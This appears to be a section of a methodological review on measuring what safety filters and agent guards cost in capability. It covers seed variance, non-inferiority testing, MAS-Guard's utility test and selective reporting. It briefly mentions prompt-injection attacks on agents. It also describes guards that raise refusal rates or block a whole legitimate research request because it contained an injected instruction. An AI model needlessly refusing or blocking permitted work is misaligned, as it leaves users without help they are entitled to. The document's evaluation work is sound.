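*Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) addresses several of these criticisms. The researchers trained agents to fly around and inspect another spacecraft, in ten runs with a safety filter and ten without. They give confidence intervals for the final agents' performance, but not for their rate of safety violations. The filter cut safety violations from 4.7% of time steps to 0.2%, but the reward fell by 6% and inspections took 8% longer.

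Fuel use, measured as the total change in speed from the thrusters, rose from 10.9 to 15.9 m/s. The researchers call this 46% increase "slightly more" in their conclusion, but it could matter a great deal to a spacecraft that can't refuel. They also tested each agent only in the configuration it had trained in, so their results combine the filter's effect on training with its effect in use. Hamilton and colleagues could separate these two effects.

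*Learning When to Act* (2026) describes a controller that chooses how long to wait between updates, where longer waits save communication. Without its shield, the average wait fell on all three tasks, for example from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds on CartPole. However, this test removed the shield and its training penalty together, so the penalty alone might explain much of the difference. The figures also come from each version's best checkpoint (a copy of the agent saved during training), and choosing the best of many checkpoints tends to overstate performance.

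### Variation between training runs

Two training runs with identical settings can produce very different agents, because chance affects the network's starting weights and the actions the agent tries. Researchers control part of this randomness with a random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator.

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained the same algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and compared the averages. A standard test found a significant difference (p = 0.0016), even though both groups used the same method. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and the researchers don't say how they chose this split, so the result shows that chance can produce a statistically significant difference but not how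 often it does.

All the papers they reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer, according to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018). Whether five is enough depends on the size of the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs roughly

number of runs ≈ 16 × (s / D)²

where s is the standard deviation between runs and D is the true difference. If returns vary by 15 points between runs, detecting a loss of 10 points takes about 36 runs per method, and detecting a loss of 5 takes about 144. More test episodes for each agent don't solve this problem, because they measure the same few agents more precisely. Ranking methods can be harder still. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking, presents evidence that reliably identifying the best algorithm on a task can take hundreds to thousands of seeds.

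Few researchers can do that many runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) therefore recommends ways to learn more from three to ten runs per task. Researchers should report a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true score, instead of a single average. To compare two methods, they should calculate the interval for the difference, because two separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear. With only three runs, even these intervals tend to be too narrow.

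Agarwal and colleagues also found that how researchers choose which score to report can reverse a ranking. The published result for CURL, a method for learning Atari games quickly, used a protocol similar to reporting the maximum score instead of the score at the end of training. When they scored DER, an older method, by the same protocol, it did far better than CURL's published result. In a comparison of 100 runs of each method, DER appeared to be better.

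The interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the scores, is recommended for reducing the influence of outliers, but it can hide a capability cost. Suppose ten agents train with a filter, and eight score 100 while two learn nothing and score 0. The ordinary mean is 80, but the interquartile mean is 100, so the filter appears to have no cost. The spacecraft inspection study used the interquartile mean for performance but the ordinary mean for safety violations, so that rare failures would still count. OmniSafe removed extreme safety costs, which kept such failures from counting.

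More recent guidance focuses more on failed runs. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026) ran two algorithms 100 times on each of 59 tasks. It points out that a confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average and shrinks as researchers add runs, even if the agents remain just as unpredictable. The standard deviation can also mislead. On one pendulum task, about 30% of PPO runs failed, but the range within one standard deviation of the mean did not include them. For instance, if 70% of runs score 800 and the rest score 0, that range is about 193 to 927.

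Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile and highlighting the learning curves of a poor, a typical and a good run. With only ten runs, the 5th percentile depends almost entirely on the worst one or two, so showing every run is simpler.

Faster simulators make more runs practical. Tomilin and colleagues trained eight methods 20 times each on their easiest tasks and measured how uncertainty fell as the number of runs grew. On average, the 95% interval was ±90% of the mean score with two runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five, and it narrowed slowly after that. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20 because the first few runs happened to agree. Tomilin and colleagues used ten runs in their main comparison, which took two weeks on one graphics processor. They estimate that the same experiments would have taken almost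 a year on Safety-Gymnasium.

*Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) found that the best hyperparameter settings can depend strongly on the seeds used to find them. It recommends tuning on one set of seeds and testing on another.

### "Not significant" does not mean "no cost"

A small or noisy test can easily miss a real cost. Suppose a chatbot refuses 1.00% of 5,000 conversations without a guard and 1.38% of another 5,000 with one. The difference is 0.38 points, the same as in Anthropic's 2025 test, but the two refusal rates are invented. Its standard error is

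√(0.0100 × 0.9900 / 5,000 + 0.0138 × 0.9862 / 5,000) ≈ 0.22 points

The 95% interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.81 points, which is 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. It includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. But the data are also compatible with a guard that nearly doubles the refusal rate. If the true increase were 0.38 points, a test of this size would fail to detect it more than half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 13,000 conversations in each group.

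Tests of agents can also be too small to show whether a guard reduces capability. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, 49 of 52 tasks were completed without a guard and 47 with each of four guards. If the runs with and without a given guard are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for the loss runs from about −6 to 14 percentage points, which includes zero.

A paired test is often more precise. The researchers run the same 5,000 conversations with and without the guard and count only those where the result changes. Suppose 24 conversations get a refusal only with the guard, and 5 get one only without it because the chatbot's answers vary. The net increase is still 19 refusals, or 0.38 points, but its standard error is only

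√(24 + 5 − 19² / 5,000) / 5,000 ≈ 0.11 points

The interval now runs from about 0.17 to 0.59 points, so the guard clearly adds refusals. Pairing helps because the same easy and difficult conversations are tested with and without the guard. Researchers can test a robot the same way by running the same trained policy from the same starting positions with the filter on and off. Training two policies from the same seed helps much less, because the runs diverge as soon as one action differs.

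To support a claim that a mechanism reduces capability only slightly, researchers need a non-inferiority test. Before testing, they choose the largest loss they would accept, called the margin. They conclude that the loss is acceptable only if the whole 95% interval for the loss lies below the margin. The table applies a margin of 1 percentage point to four possible results.

| 95% interval for added refusals, in points | Is there clear evidence of a cost? | Is the cost clearly below 1 point? |
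|---|---|---|
| 0.17 to 0.59 | Yes | Yes |
| −0.05 to 0.81 | No | Yes |
| −0.50 to 1.30 | No | No |
| 1.20 to 1.90 | Yes | No |

The third result is the one researchers are most likely to misreport as "no cost". A larger test would narrow the interval and might settle the question either way. Researchers should base the margin on what users can tolerate, and they must fix it before they see the data. Otherwise, they could choose a margin to fit the interval, such as 1 point for an interval that ends at 0.81 or 0.6 points for one that ends at 0.59.

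### How MAS-Guard passes its own test

In *MAS-Guard*, Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026) test a guard of the same name, developed at Oracle, that checks the inputs, tool calls and messages of AI agents working alone or in teams. They test it and eight other defences on six benchmarks with three agent models. They count a guard as preserving utility if the guarded agent scores no lower on benign tasks than the bottom of the unguarded agent's 95% interval. This rule resembles a non-inferiority test but sets the margin differently.

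The permitted loss therefore depends on how noisy the benchmark is. The table shows three results, including two for a rival guard called LlamaFirewall.

| Guard, benchmark and agent model | Unguarded score | Permitted loss | Guarded score | Actual loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaFirewall, ACIArena, Grok-4.3 | 70.7% | 9.6 | 65.7% | 5.0 | Pass |
| LlamaFirewall, ASB, Muse-Glimmer-30B | 42.0% | 3.3 | 38.3% | 3.7 | Fail |
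| MAS-Guard, TAMAS, Grok-4.3 | 30.1% | 3.4 | 26.8% | 3.3 | Pass |

LlamaFirewall passes with a loss of 5.0 points and fails with a loss of 3.7. ACIArena has only 99 benign tasks, so its scores are uncertain and the permitted loss is large. With a quarter as many tasks, the permitted loss would roughly double, to about 19 points. A developer could therefore make this test easier to pass by running fewer tasks. Running fewer tasks makes a proper non-inferiority test harder to pass, because it widens the interval that must stay below the margin.

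The rule also ignores the uncertainty in the guarded score. A guard whose true loss equals the permitted loss will pass about half the time. On ACIArena with Grok-4.3, for example, a guard with a true loss of 9.6 points would have about an even chance of passing.

MAS-Guard's losses are small. Its average score on benign tasks fell from 50.0% to 48.4% with GPT-5.6-Terra, from 50.7% to 50.2% with Muse-Glimmer-30B and from 59.0% to 58.4% with Grok-4.3. Each of the GPT-5.6-Terra scores has a margin of error of 2.1 points. If the errors are independent, the interval for that model's 1.6-point loss runs from about −1.4 to 4.6 points. The result would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 5 points but not one with a margin of 2. A paired analysis might give a narrower interval, but it would need the results for each task.

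The same guard cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6-Terra from 27.1% to 4.8%, so many operators would accept losing a few points of utility. The evidence supports the claim that this loss is small, but not the claim that utility is unchanged.

### Signs of selective reporting

Researchers can also make a cost look small through what they choose to report. The table lists some warning signs, with cases from earlier sections. In most of these cases the researchers disclosed the details themselves, and none shows an intention to mislead.

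| Warning sign | How a reader can check | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold chosen for its results | Look for results at other thresholds, and for separate tuning and test data | Oh and colleagues kept the threshold with the highest return and fewest violations |
| Omitted domain | Compare the headline average with the full list of tests | The 2.8-point loss that Zheng and colleagues report omits a test with a loss of 18.1 points |
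| Copied rival scores | Search earlier studies for identical figures | Several figures from Xiong and colleagues match those of Ma and colleagues exactly, which may mean a shared source |
| Test made by the seller | Recalculate the result without that test | Enkrypt AI staff created three of the five attack sets in a study that ranked their guard highly |
| Changed denominator | Convert percentages back into counts | Opus 4.8 flagged 28.1% or 83.0% of toxin stand-ins, depending on whether refusals counted |

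Untuned rivals are harder to detect because readers have to compare how much help each system got, and the details are often in an appendix. Kachuee and colleagues used a language model to write MAS-Guard's policies for each benchmark from its documentation and sample tasks that were not used for testing. On AgentLeak, a privacy benchmark, they also filled in the policy for each test case from that case's list of permitted and forbidden information. ToolSafe, one of the rivals, ran with its released model and standard threshold.

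The comparison therefore shows how MAS-Guard performs when someone writes detailed policies for it, but not how much of its advantage comes from those policies rather than from its design. Default settings can also make a competing method perform much worse. When Henderson and colleagues changed only the size of PPO's policy network, its average return on the simulated running task fell from 2,201 to −1,180.

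Kachuee and colleagues also rebuilt one of their six benchmarks, OmniLeak, because the original code and data were unavailable. OmniLeak supplies 500 of the 1,850 benign tasks, so it strongly affects the average. Leaving it out raises MAS-Guard's loss with Grok-4.3 from 0.6 to about 1.4 points but lowers the loss with GPT-5.6-Terra from 1.6 points to less than 1. The rebuilt test therefore didn't consistently favour MAS-Guard on benign tasks.

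An omitted measure can matter as much as an omitted domain. Kachuee and colleagues did not measure how many legitimate tasks agents completed under attack. In one of their examples, a user's research request contained a malicious instruction. MAS-Guard blocked the whole input, so the attack failed but the agent did none of the research.

### Preregistration, released logs and outside evaluation

Researchers preregister a study by publishing a dated plan before they run the test. For a study of capability cost, the plan would name the tasks, baseline, thresholds, main score, number of runs and largest acceptable loss. Readers could then see whether the researchers later dropped a benchmark or changed how they counted refusals. Muruaga did part of this by setting a 2-point equivalence margin in advance.

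Preregistering a plan doesn't fix a poor test. Even if developers preregistered the rule that Kachuee and colleagues used, a noisy benchmark would still be easier to pass. Developers could also run private trials first and register only the tests they expect their product to pass. For commercial systems, the plan needs to name the exact version.

Released logs let other people check the calculations. With a result for every task, a reader could run a paired test, leave out a doubtful benchmark or count refusals differently. For training experiments, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises saving enough information to rerun each seed. A rerun need not match the original exactly, since some GPU calculations vary slightly, but the conclusions should not depend on one hidden seed.

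Published logs don't show runs that the researchers left out, and privacy or security concerns may prevent researchers from releasing everything. Kachuee and colleagues withhold the exact instructions for MAS-Guard's classifiers because attackers could use them to find ways around the guard. They acknowledge that this makes their results harder to reproduce and are considering giving other researchers controlled access.

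Outside evaluators have less reason to favour a particular product, and the developers of *BELLS-O* built it in response to benchmarks they consider biased towards vendors. But an independent comparison can still be unfair, for example if the evaluator runs every guard at its default settings. Outside evaluators can also rarely switch off a commercial chatbot's safeguards to measure the baseline. Evaluation can be expensive too. Kachuee and colleagues estimate that the computing for their main comparison cost about $14,000, and that the whole project, including development runs and tests with parts of MAS-Guard switched off, cost about $80,000.
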